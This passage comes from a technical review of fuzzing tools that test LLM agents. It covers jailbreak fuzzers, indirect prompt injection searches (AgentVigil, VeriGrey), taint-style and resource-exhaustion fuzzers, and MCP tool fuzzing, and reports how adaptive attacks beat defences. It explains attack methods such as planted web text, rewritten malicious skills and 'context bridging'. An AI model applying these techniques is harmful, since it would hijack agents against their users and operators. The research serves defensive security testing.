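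LogicHunter generated about 40,000 tests, of which roughly 11,000 failed. After it removed duplicates and faulty tests, about 3,300 failures remained. An investigating agent then read the documentation and source code and ran further experiments. LogicHunter reported a bug only if four independent sessions agreed.

The campaign found 40 previously unknown bugs. Developers had confirmed 30 of them and fixed 26. Thirty-two were silent failures, which don't raise an exception. One was in a LlamaIndex component that stores relations between items and is supposed to ignore any it has already stored. It saved relations in one Python data type but looked for duplicates in another, so it never found a match and stored the same relation repeatedly. In an application that uses these relations to select tools, the duplicates could bias the selection.

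Unlike Hui and colleagues, Long and colleagues also evaluate the tests separately from the oracle. Four competing test generators found no bugs with their own oracles. Long and colleagues applied LogicHunter's oracle and a manual check to the 506 relevant failures from these tools. Only one was a genuine bug, and LogicHunter had already found it. This shows that the competing tools generated less useful tests and lacked a suitable oracle. Hui and colleagues could make the same comparison by applying FLARE's judges to the logs of LLM-Fuzzer's runs.

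### How reliable is an automated verdict?

To test the oracle itself, two developers labelled 1,000 failed tests and found 28 genuine bugs. Long and colleagues then measured the oracle's precision, the share of its reports that were genuine, and its recall, the share of genuine bugs that it reported:

| Oracle | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure counts as a bug | 2.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 reads the test and the error | 29.3% | 59.3% |
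| LogicHunter's investigating agent, using GPT-5-mini | 91.2% | 72.1% |

The investigating agent did much better despite using a weaker model. Requiring four sessions to agree raised its precision from 67% to 91% but lowered its recall from 86% to 71%. On a separate set of 31 known bugs, the agent found 61%, while GPT-5.2 without tools found 70%. Long and colleagues explain that the agent needs stronger evidence before it reports a bug, and some real bugs are hard to reproduce.

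FLARE's judges work more like GPT-5.2 in this experiment. They read a condensed log but, as described, can't inspect the code or rerun the application. However, the 29% precision doesn't transfer to FLARE, because precision depends on how common genuine failures are. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged about 4.2% of the harmless failures, but these outnumbered the real bugs by 35 to 1. If half of the cases had been genuine bugs, the same judge would have had a precision of about 93%:

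0.593 ÷ (0.593 + 0.042) ≈ 0.93

Multi-agent applications fail often, so FLARE's reports could be mostly correct even if its judges are no better than GPT-5.2 was here. The reports could also contain many false alarms, as ToolFuzz's did. Two people who had not worked on FLARE could check this by reading the full logs behind the 56 reports and a sample of runs that FLARE marked as passing, and by rerunning the reported failures with the applications' original settings.

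## Black-box security fuzzing

A black-box security fuzzer needs only a way to put text where the agent will read it and a way to check whether the attacker achieved their goal. It does not need the application's code or a specification.

### What the attacker controls

Suppose ShortsMaker's script writer could look up facts online. A user asks for a video about volcanoes, and the script writer opens a web page with a hidden instruction to advertise a certain product. This is an indirect prompt injection, and it succeeds if the finished video advertises the product.

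Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTVIGIL*, make four assumptions about such attacks:

- The user is honest and asks for something legitimate.
- The attacker can change some outside source, such as a product page or a calendar event, but not the user's request, the agent's code or its model.
- The attacker can use the agent like any other customer and practise on similar tasks.
- After each attempt, the attacker learns only whether it succeeded, for example by checking whether an email with stolen information has arrived.

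They exclude users who misuse their own agent and attacks on the servers that run it.

A tester often has no more access than this attacker. Companies that sell agents generally keep the code and the model private, so customers can only test an agent from outside. Even developers who can read their own application's code usually can't inspect the commercial model it uses. A black-box tool also doesn't have to be adapted to each agent's internal design.

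### From jailbreaks to injected instructions

AgentVigil builds on fuzzers for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user and controls the whole input. Yu, Lin and colleagues adapted the fuzzing loop to jailbreaks in *GPTFUZZER* (2023) and reported success rates above 90% against ChatGPT and Llama 2. They renamed the tool in *LLM-Fuzzer* (2024).

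LLM-Fuzzer starts with 77 human-written templates, each with a slot for a forbidden question. A language model alters a template by writing a similar one, combining it with another, or lengthening, shortening or rephrasing it. A smaller model then judges whether the target's response is harmful. Yu and colleagues trained this judge on responses they had labelled by hand, and it classified 96% of the held-out responses correctly. LLM-Fuzzer adds successful templates to the pool and discards the others.

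To choose the next template, LLM-Fuzzer uses Monte Carlo tree search, as Lyu and colleagues' fuzzer for coding agents does. The search starts at the root of the tree and repeatedly moves to the child (a mutant of the current template) with the highest value of:

average reward + √(2 ln(parent's visits) ÷ own visits)

The first term favours templates that have led to successes, and the second favours those that the search has rarely tried. A standard search always continues to the end of a branch, so it never mutates a template that already has children. Yu and colleagues therefore give the search a 10% chance of stopping early at each step. They also reduce the reward for long paths so the search doesn't keep refining one family of templates. If a mutant gets 18 harmful responses out of 20 at the end of a path of three templates, its reward is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

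*PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) moved from jailbreaks to prompt injection, where the attacker's text overrides the developer's instructions. The attacker still types directly into a single model. PromptFuzz first tries every seed with every kind of mutation against a set of practice defences. It then devotes most of its testing to the seeds and mutations that worked best.

In one experiment, PromptFuzz tried to extract a secret code from GPT-3.5 protected by 150 different defence prompts. The percentages show how many defences the attacks beat:

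| Source of the attacks | Best single prompt | Best five together | All prompts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 initial seeds | 20.7% | 44.0% | 74.7% |
| GPTFuzzer, adapted to injection | 35.3% | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| PromptFuzz | 64.9% | 84.0% | 92.9% |

PromptFuzz did best on all three measures, but a success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. In the first row, the same 80 prompts score 21%, 44% or 75%, depending on how many of them are counted.

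### How AgentVigil searches

AgentVigil, whose earlier versions had the titles AgentFuzzer and AgentXploit, applies this approach to agents that read outside material. It works as follows:

1. **Collect seeds.** Wang and colleagues gathered attack templates from earlier research, online sources and their own ideas. The templates have placeholders for details such as the user's task and the attacker's goal, so one template can serve many attacks.
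2. **Score the seeds.** AgentVigil tries the templates on a set of test scenarios, each of which pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal.
3. **Select a seed.** It picks the seed with the highest priority, or the top two if it is going to combine them.
4. **Mutate it.** A language model makes one of the same five kinds of change as in LLM-Fuzzer, chosen at random.
5. **Run the agent and check the result.** AgentVigil plants the new text where the agent should find it. The benchmark's own code then checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved, for example by inspecting the state of a simulated email account.
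6. **Score and store the mutant.** AgentVigil adds the mutant to the pool and returns to step 3.

The score combines the success rate with a bonus for new successes:

score = successes ÷ *n* + *b* × new successes ÷ *n*

Here *n* is the number of scenarios tried and *b* is the weight of the bonus. A success is new if no earlier prompt in the campaign succeeded in that scenario. If a mutant succeeds in 9 of 20 scenarios, 3 of them new, and *b* is 0.5, its score is 0.45 + 0.075 = 0.525.

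The same prompt would score only 0.45 if AgentVigil tested it later, when other prompts had already succeeded in those three scenarios. The published algorithm doesn't recalculate old scores, so seeds tested early have an advantage.

AgentVigil then calculates each seed's priority:

priority = score + *c* × √(ln(*T* + 1) ÷ (*v* + *ε*))

*T* is the total number of visits to all seeds, *v* is the number of visits to this seed, and *c* sets how strongly the search favours rarely visited seeds. The small number *ε* prevents division by zero. Each time AgentVigil tests a mutant, it adds one visit to each of the mutant's ancestors.

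The following invented example has three seeds and 12 visits in total, with *c* = 0.5 and a negligible *ε*:

| Seed | Score | Visits | Exploration term | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 8 | 0.283 | 0.883 |
| B | 0.525 | 2 | 0.566 | 1.091 |
| C | 0.200 | 2 | 0.566 | 0.766 |

AgentVigil selects B even though A has the higher score, because it has already tried many mutants of A. If B is a mutant of A, testing B's next mutant raises B's visit count to 3 and A's to 9.

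Wang and colleagues describe this as a form of Monte Carlo tree search, but it uses the tree much less than LLM-Fuzzer does. It compares all the stored seeds at once instead of moving down from the root, and uses the tree only to count visits. It also doesn't pass results back to the ancestors, so B's priority falls by the same amount whether its mutants all succeed or all fail.

Wang and colleagues don't state how many visits a new mutant starts with. If it starts with none and *ε* is 0.001, its exploration term in this example is about 26, far more than any score can offset. Every round adds at least one such mutant, so AgentVigil would always choose the highest-scoring seed it hadn't yet mutated.

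### Is AgentVigil coverage-guided?

AgentVigil is guided by attack success, with a bonus for succeeding in a variety of scenarios. Wang and colleagues call the scoring coverage-guided because of this bonus. This isn't the usual sense of the term, since the bonus measures coverage of the tester's list of scenarios, not of the agent's code or behaviour.

The difference matters most when an attack fails. Suppose one prompt has no effect on an agent, while another gets it to open a secret file but not to send the contents. A fuzzer that records tool calls could detect that the second prompt came much closer to succeeding, but AgentVigil counts both attempts as failures.

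Successes can be misleading too. If an agent emails the attacker a bank statement in one scenario and a calendar in another, AgentVigil may award the bonus twice, even though the agent made the same mistake with the same tool.

Testing each prompt in many scenarios gives the search some measure of progress, because a prompt that succeeds in 9 of 20 scenarios scores higher than one that succeeds in 4. This helps only if some attacks already succeed. If the tester cares about only one scenario, every prompt scores zero until the first success. The search then has no guidance, as in the toy program that compares all four characters with "bad!" at once. This explains why Wang and colleagues emphasize good initial seeds so heavily.

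The earlier tools aren't coverage-guided in the usual sense either. Yu and colleagues state that code coverage does not guide LLM-Fuzzer. PromptFuzz reports coverage, but defines it as the share of defences that at least one prompt has beaten.

### Results on two benchmarks

Wang and colleagues tested AgentVigil on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used for VeriGrey, and on VWA-adv, a benchmark for agents that browse websites. In VWA-adv, the attacker tries either to mislead the agent about what it sees, such as an object's colour, or to make it do something else, such as adding an item to the shopping cart. The success rates were:

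| | AgentDojo | VWA-adv |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind the agent | o3-mini | GPT-4o |
| Scenarios used in the search | 142 | 99 |
| Mutants generated | 30 | 100 |
| Benchmark's handwritten attacks | 38% | 36% |
| AgentVigil's initial seeds | 63% | 54% |
| AgentVigil after the search | 71% | 70% |

AgentVigil nearly doubled the success rate of the handwritten attacks, but much of the gain came from its initial seeds. On AgentDojo, the seeds added 25 percentage points and the search added 8. On VWA-adv, the seeds added 18 points and the search added 16.

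The number of attempts may also have contributed. On AgentDojo, Wang and colleagues count a scenario as a success if any selected prompt succeeds, and they selected the five highest-scoring prompts for the transfer tests. They don't say how many attempts the handwritten attacks had. On VWA-adv, the five selected prompts reached only 60% on the scenarios used in the search, so the 70% probably counts successes by a larger set of prompts.

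AgentVigil's advantage was smaller on a later version of o3-mini. In Wang and colleagues' table, it succeeded in 73% of the search scenarios, compared with 47% for AgentDojo's handwritten attacks. The accompanying text gives 72% and 50%. With either pair of figures, AgentVigil's success rate was about one and a half times that of the handwritten attacks.

Wang and colleagues tested which parts of AgentVigil matter by running two reduced versions on AgentDojo. In one, they replaced the initial seeds with the benchmark's handwritten attacks, and progress stopped after about four rounds. In the other, they replaced the scoring and selection with random choice, and progress was markedly slower. They conclude that all three components are critical, but because they removed the scoring and selection together, the experiment doesn't show what either contributes alone or whether the bonus for new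 successes helps.

Chance may also affect which seeds AgentVigil selects. To save money, Wang and colleagues tested each new mutant on AgentDojo with a random quarter of the user tasks and attacker goals. If this means a quarter of the scenarios, each score is based on about 35 runs. For a prompt that succeeds half the time, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so two equally good prompts could easily score 10 points apart. Even so, testing 30 mutants would require more than 1,000 agent runs, and Wang and colleagues list the heavy computation as a limitation.

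Wang and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on a copy of a shopping website. A user asked the agent to find a screen protector and list reviewers who mentioned fingerprint resistance. A planted review then sent the agent to an address the attacker chose. The website runs on software that real shops use, so the scenario is realistic. But they give no success rate, so the demonstration shows only that the attack can work.

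### Unseen tasks and other models

Wang and colleagues then tried the five best prompts on scenarios that the search hadn't used:

| Benchmark | Model behind the agent | Handwritten attacks | AgentVigil |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | o3-mini (target of the search) | 34% | 65% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 43% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 25% | 19% |
| AgentDojo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
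| VWA-adv | GPT-4o (target of the search) | 44% | 59% |
| VWA-adv | GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 54% |
| VWA-adv | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50% | 67% |
| VWA-adv | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 42% |

The prompts worked almost as well on new scenarios as on those used in the search, at least against the same model. This is good evidence that they weren't merely fitted to particular scenarios. However, Wang and colleagues split AgentDojo by scenario, so the same user task or attacker goal could appear in both halves, paired differently. Entirely new tasks and goals would be a harder test.

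AgentVigil's prompts transferred much less reliably to other models. They did worse than the handwritten ones against GPT-4o on AgentDojo and against Claude on both benchmarks. Wang and colleagues suspect that Claude is more vulnerable to simpler prompts. According to Promptfoo, a vendor of testing tools, a 2026 paper also found large gaps in transfer between model families on AgentDojo. A tester should therefore run the search again for each model. The percentages are also weak evidence about today's agents, since all the models in the table date from 2024 or early 2025.

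### Defences and adaptive attacks

The most informative experiment concerns defences. Wang and colleagues took the prompts they had found for the undefended o3-mini agent and tried them against three defences from AgentDojo:

| Defence | Handwritten attacks | AgentVigil's existing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 71% |
| A separate model screens for injected instructions | 13% | 25% |
| Special markers surround tool outputs, and the agent is told to put the user first | 36% | 49% |
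| The user's request is repeated after each tool call | 21% | 12% |

Repeating the user's request appeared to be the best defence against the prompts AgentVigil had already found, cutting their success rate from 71% to 12%. But it offered no visible protection against an attacker who could adapt to it. When Wang and colleagues ran a new search against the agent with this defence in place, AgentVigil's success rate reached 74%.

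They didn't repeat this experiment with the other two defences, so the 25% and 49% could also be far too low. The same is true of VWA-adv, where three defences reduced the success rate of the existing prompts from 60% to between 27% and 33%. These figures measure how well a defence blocks attacks designed for an undefended agent, and an attacker who can practise on the defended agent may do much better.

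### What black-box results leave open

A successful attack proves that the system is vulnerable but doesn't show which component failed. If ShortsMaker's video advertises the attacker's product, the script writer may have obeyed the hidden instruction. Or the script writer may have quoted the instruction in its script as a warning, and the voice actor may have obeyed it. The developer would fix these two faults in different places, but the black-box tester sees the same video in both cases.

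A failed black-box attack is hard to interpret because the agent may have read the injected instruction and ignored it, tried to follow it and made a mistake, or never opened the page that contained it. Only the first case suggests that the agent can resist the attack. The tester also can't tell which tools and agents the campaign never reached, so a dangerous tool could go untested without the results showing it.

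For the same reason, a search that finds nothing doesn't show that an agent is safe. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the search stopped making progress early with weaker seeds, although better seeds showed that many more attacks were possible. A tester who had tried only the existing prompts against the repeated request would also have missed most of the successful attacks.

More attempts provide only limited assurance. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate of such attempts is below about 0.3%. But this bound applies only to prompts generated in the same way for the same scenarios, so an attacker using a different kind of prompt could succeed more often. The attempts in a fuzzing campaign also aren't independent, because most are variations on earlier ones.

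## Security fuzzing that uses internal information

A tester with access to an agent's internals can find out why an attack failed, and several security fuzzers use such information to guide their search. VeriGrey records the tool calls in each run. AgentFuzz and ChainFuzzer search the source code for operations that an attacker could misuse. AgentDoS analyses how an agent manages its resources, and ToFu measures which parts of a tool's code each test reaches.

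### How VeriGrey searches

Zhang and colleagues designed VeriGrey for defenders, such as developers who want to know whether an outside tool could hijack their agent. The developer adds a logging wrapper wherever the agent calls its tools. The wrapper records the tool's name and arguments, then passes the call on unchanged. In Python, this takes one extra line per call site, although the developer may have to search the code to find every site.

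Each campaign tests one user task against a list of attacker's goals:

1. VeriGrey inserts each goal into a standard attack template, which gives one seed per goal.
2. It runs the agent once with each seed and stores the resulting series of tool calls.
3. It picks a seed, and a language model rewrites it.
4. It runs the agent with the new prompt. A hand-written check for each goal determines whether the attack succeeded.
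5. If the attack failed but led to a new series of tool calls, VeriGrey keeps the prompt as a seed. Prompts that also led to a new tool or a new transition between tools get more mutations.

VeriGrey saves successful prompts as findings but doesn't mutate them further, while AgentVigil favours prompts that have already succeeded. This difference suits their aims, since AgentVigil is meant to find prompts that work in many scenarios, whereas VeriGrey needs only one success per goal.

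Step 3 contains VeriGrey's other main idea, which Zhang and colleagues call context bridging. Models have become better at recognising injected instructions that are unrelated to the user's request. VeriGrey therefore uses its language model to invent a reason why the attacker's goal is a necessary part of the user's task. For ShortsMaker, the invented reason might be that a video about volcanoes has to include the attacker's advertisement.

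The language model also receives the tool calls from the failed attempt, which help it identify what went wrong. If the agent never departed from its task, the invented reason was probably unconvincing. If the agent tried to comply and got stuck, the instructions need more detail.

Context bridging depends on knowing the user's task, which a real attacker may have to guess. Guessing is fairly easy for someone who controls a code-scanning tool, but harder for someone who plants text on a public web page. Zhang and colleagues describe the task as inferred, but their published algorithm passes the actual task to the rewriting step, so they may have tested the attack as if every guess were perfect.

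### VeriGrey and a black-box baseline

Zhang and colleagues ran one campaign for each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with at most 100 agent runs per campaign. Each campaign had 8.7 attacker's goals on average, which allowed about 11 runs per goal. The table shows the average share of goals achieved at least once:

| Model | Black-box baseline | VeriGrey | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 33.0 points |
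| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 10.6 points |
| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 14.1 points |

VeriGrey outperformed the baseline with all three models, but by different margins. In each campaign, the same model ran the agent and wrote the attacks, so VeriGrey's weaker result with Gemini could mean that the agent resisted well or that the model wrote poor attacks. With Qwen-3, the baseline already achieved every goal in the messaging tasks, which left VeriGrey less room to improve on it.

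AgentVigil's code wasn't public at the time, so Zhang and colleagues wrote their own black-box fuzzer, inspired by AgentVigil, as the baseline. As they describe it, this fuzzer adds every new prompt to the pool and mutates each seed once. It starts from the same standard template as VeriGrey and has no equivalent of AgentVigil's scoring. Wang and colleagues had found that AgentVigil progressed more slowly without its scoring and stopped improving early without its own seeds, so the original tool might have done better than the 37.7% suggests.

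### How much the tool calls contribute

VeriGrey differs from the baseline mainly by using context bridging and feedback from tool calls. Only the feedback requires internal access. Context bridging needs only a guess about what the user wants, so a black-box tester could use it too.

Zhang and colleagues switched off each feature in turn, using GPT-4.1. With the baseline as an approximate version of VeriGrey without either feature, their results form a two-by-two table:

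| | Without context bridging | With context bridging |
|---|---|---|
| Without tool-call feedback | 37.7% (baseline) | 59.6% |
| With tool-call feedback | 44.0% | 70.7% |

Removing the feedback from the full version lowered the result by 11.1 points. Removing context bridging lowered it by 25.8 points according to the paper, or 26.7 if calculated from the percentages in the table. The feedback therefore added about 6 points without context bridging and 11 with it. This is between a fifth and a third of the 33-point gap, and most of the rest comes from better mutations.

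The two features probably help each other. Context bridging gives the agent a convincing reason to attempt the attacker's goal, and the tool calls then show how far the agent got. Without that reason, the agent more often ignores the injection, so there is less progress to record. The baseline's instructions for rewriting prompts may differ from VeriGrey's in other ways, so the 6-point figure is less reliable than the 11-point one.

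Zhang and colleagues also don't specify whether the language model still saw the tool calls from failed attempts in the version without feedback. If it didn't, some of the 11 points could come from better diagnosis of failures rather than better seed selection.

The feedback made the most difference for goals that AgentDojo labels hard. But these labels are a poor guide to how difficult a goal is for an attacker. The full version achieved 43.3% of the hard goals but 30.1% of the medium ones, and the baseline also did worse on medium goals than on hard ones with all three models. AgentDojo bases the labels on both the number of steps and the sensitivity of the action, so a long but innocuous task could count as hard.

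### Attacks on defended agents

Zhang and colleagues tested four defences on a random third of the benchmark, again with GPT-4.1. Both fuzzers ran their searches against the defended agent, so they could adapt to the defence. The last column shows how often the agent completed the user's task when there was no attack.

| Defence | Baseline's goals achieved | VeriGrey's goals achieved | User tasks completed without an attack |
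|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 69.7% | 85.0% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool call | 17.4% | 65.2% | 86.5% |
| Mark tool outputs as untrusted | 36.4% | 67.6% | 81.0% |
| Stop the agent if a classifier detects an injection | 5.2% | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| Choose the permitted tools in advance | 12.8% | 17.4% | 81.7% |

A weak fuzzer can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Repeating the request as a defence hardly changed VeriGrey's success rate, though it looks effective when tested only with the baseline. This agrees with AgentVigil's 74% success rate after searching against the same kind of defence.

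The classifier stopped many attacks but also interrupted a lot of legitimate work. Choosing the tools in advance let the agent complete far more of its tasks. Under this defence, a model lists the tools that the user's task requires before the agent starts, and the agent can't call any others. VeriGrey achieved slightly fewer attack goals against this defence than against the classifier, although the classifier stopped more of the baseline's attacks. Persuasive wording can't help an attack that needs an unlisted tool, because the attacker's text arrives after the list is fixed. The defence doesn't block attacks that use only listed tools.

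### Tests on Gemini CLI and OpenClaw

Zhang and colleagues also tested Gemini CLI against ten attack goals while it fixed one bug in a web framework. A security scanner under the attacker's control supplied the injections. VeriGrey achieved nine of the goals, and the baseline achieved six. With the tools chosen in advance, the counts fell to five and three, respectively.

In one case, the agent tried twice to carry out the attacker's goal and failed, using a different shell command each time. A black-box fuzzer would have recorded two identical failures, but VeriGrey treated the commands as new behaviour and continued from there until an attack succeeded.

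These numbers come from a single user task and could easily change if the experiment were repeated. With the defence in place, the baseline achieved three goals, including one it had failed to achieve without the defence. The defence is unlikely to have made the attack easier, so this was probably chance.

For OpenClaw, a personal assistant, the attack came through skills, which are packages of code and instructions that users can download. Zhang and colleagues started with ten malicious skills from a public archive. OpenClaw followed the malicious instructions in only one of them, regardless of the model. VeriGrey then rewrote the skills, with up to 20 agent runs for each:

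| Model behind OpenClaw | Original skills that worked | Rewritten skills that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

An agent that rejects known malicious skills may therefore still accept altered versions of them. However, eight of the ten skills tried the same kind of attack, installing a malicious package. The test also didn't include a black-box fuzzer, so the results don't show whether recording the tool calls helped.

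### Dangerous operations as targets

The target of AgentFuzz and ChainFuzzer is set before the agent runs. Both search for taint-style vulnerabilities, using methods developed for ordinary software.

Taint analysis marks data that an attacker can control, follows it through the program, and checks whether it reaches a dangerous operation, such as running a command or querying a database. The point where the data enters is called the source, and the dangerous operation is called the sink.

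Suppose ShortsMaker had a tool that calculates a video's length by running an expression such as "3 * 20" as Python code. The user puts the expression in the request, and the model copies it into a tool call. A malicious user could supply other code instead. The fault is in the tool, because it runs whatever the model passes on. A tool that accepted only arithmetic would be safe even if an attacker fully controlled what the model passed to it.

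Static taint analysis looks for such paths without running the program. Agent code is hard to analyze this way because it often looks up a tool by the name that the model returned, so the analysis can't tell which tool will run. The analysis also can't confirm that an attack would work. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues) tested an earlier static tool, LLMSmith, on 20 open-source agents and found that only 10 of its 342 reports were real vulnerabilities.

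Directed fuzzing steers tests towards a chosen place in the code by favouring inputs that get closer to it. It doesn't reward new behaviour elsewhere. In the toy program from the first section, with the crash as the target, "badd" is one condition away and "good" is four away. The method suits taint-style vulnerabilities because the tester can list the dangerous operations in advance.

### AgentFuzz: from an operation to a request

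AgentFuzz, the tool that Liu and colleagues built, uses directed fuzzing on agents whose users may be malicious, whereas AgentVigil assumes an honest user. AgentFuzz works as follows:

1. Static analysis finds each dangerous operation in the agent's code and the chain of functions that leads to it.
2. A language model reads the names of these functions and writes a request that should make the agent use them. This often works because developers name components after what they do.
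3. AgentFuzz runs the agent on the request and records which functions execute.
4. It selects the most promising request and changes it. It can reword the request so that the agent picks the right component, or change the data in the request to satisfy a condition in the code.
5. When a run reaches the dangerous operation, AgentFuzz adds a harmless test value to the request and checks whether this value arrives there.

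AgentFuzz uses constraint solving, as in classical white-box fuzzing, to satisfy conditions in the code. If a tool accepts only text that contains a certain keyword, the solver produces an argument with that keyword. AgentFuzz then finds the part of the request that the model had copied into the old argument and replaces it.

The request with the highest score goes next:

score = 0.5 × semantic score + 0.5 ÷ distance − 0.2 × *s* − 0.1 × *c*

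The semantic score is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the executed functions match the target chain. The distance is the number of steps between the run and the dangerous operation. The last two terms keep the fuzzer from getting stuck. In these terms, *s* is the number of times the fuzzer has selected this request, and *c* is the number of times it has selected this chain.

With these weights, the semantic score matters far more than the distance. A request with a rating of 8 that stops four steps short scores 4.125 before penalties, while one with a rating of 6 that stops one step short scores 3.5. If both belong to the same chain, AgentFuzz would select the first request four times before switching to the second.

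Liu and colleagues found 828 places in the 20 agents where the code calls a dangerous operation, and gave AgentFuzz five minutes for each. It reported 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of the agents. The researchers confirmed all 34 by hand and notified the developers. The abstract gives the number of CVE identifiers (reference numbers in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities) as 23, but one passage in the paper gives it as 27.

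They also switched off parts of AgentFuzz to see what each contributed:

| Version of AgentFuzz | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| Full version | 34 |
| No semantic score | 27 |
| Random choice of requests | 26 |
| No mutation | 25 |
| Generic attack strings as first requests | 19 |

Using only distance, the traditional signal for directed fuzzing, found just one more vulnerability than random choice. The initial requests mattered most, and 25 of the 34 vulnerabilities needed no mutation. Much of the benefit of reading the source code therefore came before the search began, from knowing which functions to target and how to request them.

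AgentFuzz probably missed some vulnerabilities. Liu and colleagues give a recall of 97%, but this counts only vulnerabilities they already knew about. They also inspected 83 places where AgentFuzz had reported no vulnerability and found one, which required two requests in the same chat. At that rate, all 794 such places would contain about 10. With only one case in the sample, the true number could be from one to about 50, so the recall could be much lower.

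### AgentDoS: exhausting an agent's resources

An attacker can also disable an agent by making it use too many resources. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues look for such vulnerabilities with AgentDoS, another directed fuzzer. AgentDoS first analyses how the agent manages its resources over their lifetime. A language model then writes requests that use particular functions of the agent and push it to consume too much.

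AgentDoS found 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 open-source agents, and 15 of the vulnerabilities had received CVE identifiers by the time of publication. The finding is serious because the affected agents are widely used, and 15 of the 16 have more than 10,000 stars on GitHub.

Some legitimate requests, such as making a long video, take a lot of computing time, so a tester has to decide how much is too much for a given request. Excessive use is clearest when one request stops the agent from serving anyone else.

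Tools that find vulnerabilities can also help attackers. The public files for *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (2026) contain the 20 agents and the tools used for comparison, but researchers who want AgentDoS itself have to apply and pass a review.

### ChainFuzzer: flaws that span several tools

AgentFuzz targets one vulnerable component at a time. But an agent may download text with one tool, save it to a file with another, and run the file with a third. Each step can look reasonable on its own, yet together they let untrusted text run as code. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuzzer for such combinations of tools.

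ChainFuzzer first finds tools whose inputs can reach a dangerous operation. It then traces those inputs back to tools that could supply them, either directly or through a shared file or database. A language model removes any resulting tool chains that no realistic task would require. In 20 open-source applications with 998 tools, 2,388 chains remained. Wu and colleagues checked 200 of them by hand and judged 183 (91.5%) correct.

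ChainFuzzer next tries to make the agent follow a chain. It writes a request, runs the agent, and compares the recorded tool calls with the intended ones. A language model then identifies what went wrong, such as a missing file, and edits only the relevant part of the request. ChainFuzzer accepts a request once the agent has followed the whole chain five times in a row.

In tests on the 200 sampled chains, the agent followed the intended chain in 27% of runs with the first version of a request and in 95% after this feedback was used to edit it. Recorded tool calls seem especially useful here because ChainFuzzer compares them with a specific target chain, whereas VeriGrey only checks whether they are new.

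Finally, ChainFuzzer adds a test attack to the request or to outside material that the agent will read. If the model refuses, the fuzzer changes the form of the attack but keeps the rest of the request. Wu and colleagues report that this raised the success rate from 18% to 89%. But they measured the rate on vulnerabilities that ChainFuzzer had already confirmed, so it could be much lower for all reachable chains.

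The conditions for reporting a vulnerability depend on the operation:

| Operation | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Running a system command | The attack influenced the arguments of the call |
| Running program code | The attack influenced the code, and the test value had its expected effect |
| Contacting a network address | The attack influenced the destination, and the request went to an internal or specially designated address |
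| Querying a database or filling in a template | The attack influenced the text, and the test value had its expected effect |

ChainFuzzer reported 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of them required more than one tool. Without the search for chains, it found only the 63 that involved a single tool. The 302 vulnerabilities do not necessarily involve multiple agents, because one agent can call every tool in a chain.

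The 365 reports may come from fewer than 365 separate faults, because several chains can end in the same tool, and a stricter check in that tool could block them all. ChainFuzzer identified only 199 tools with a reachable dangerous operation, so even if all of them were vulnerable, each would account for 1.8 reports on average. ChainFuzzer confirmed the 365 by reproducing them, but Wu and colleagues mention no CVE identifiers or replies from developers.

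### ToFu: testing the tools directly

Getting a model to make a particular tool call takes time and often fails. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) bypass the model and call the tools directly with hostile arguments. They argue that a tool should never trust its arguments, because an attacker may have influenced the text the model used to produce them. They also show that text the model merely repeated could trigger a tool call in six agent frameworks.

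ToFu tests tools on servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. It reads each tool's description to work out what the tool's arguments mean. For example, the description "a file within the workspace" implies that the tool shouldn't open files anywhere else. A language model uses the description to select checks from a library of 74 and to write the first test inputs.

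After that, ToFu fuzzes the tool much like ordinary software. It changes the arguments, keeps inputs that reach new parts of the code, and watches for violations without using a language model. Coverage can work well because the tool is conventional code whose conditions separate one behaviour from another. The technique doesn't show how an agent would use the tool, and Ananto and colleagues leave multi-agent systems to future work.

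ToFu can recognise a violation in two ways. For tools written in Python, it can trace operations such as opening a file or contacting a network address, and check what the tool did. It can also check the outcome, and report a violation if the tool accepts an argument it should have rejected.

Ananto and colleagues tested servers with 3,405 tools between them, although many of the tools could not run without accounts or outside services. ToFu reported 508 candidate bugs. After the researchers removed 103 false alarms and 152 duplicates, 253 bugs remained, in 118 of the 273 servers:

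| Type of bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Hostile text appears unchanged in the output | 115 |
| The tool reaches files outside the permitted folder | 64 |
| Hostile text can forge or corrupt log entries | 58 |
| The tool contacts an address it should not | 7 |
| The tool discloses data | 5 |
| Hostile text runs as a system command | 3 |
| The tool leaves a temporary file behind | 1 |

More than two-thirds of the bugs concern text in outputs or logs. Many of these are probably less serious than bugs that allow a command to run, since they do harm only if another program or a person handles the text carelessly. The 64 bugs that allow access to files outside the permitted folder are more worrying, because they break a limit that users may rely on.

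ToFu also measures directly how much internal information adds to the verdict. In one run of the whole experiment, it reported 169 candidate bugs in Python servers, but only 107 when the tracers' evidence was removed. In JavaScript servers, where ToFu has no such tracers, the number fell only from 267 to 266. The tracers therefore added 62 candidates in Python servers, 58% more than the other checks found, although these figures include false alarms and duplicates.

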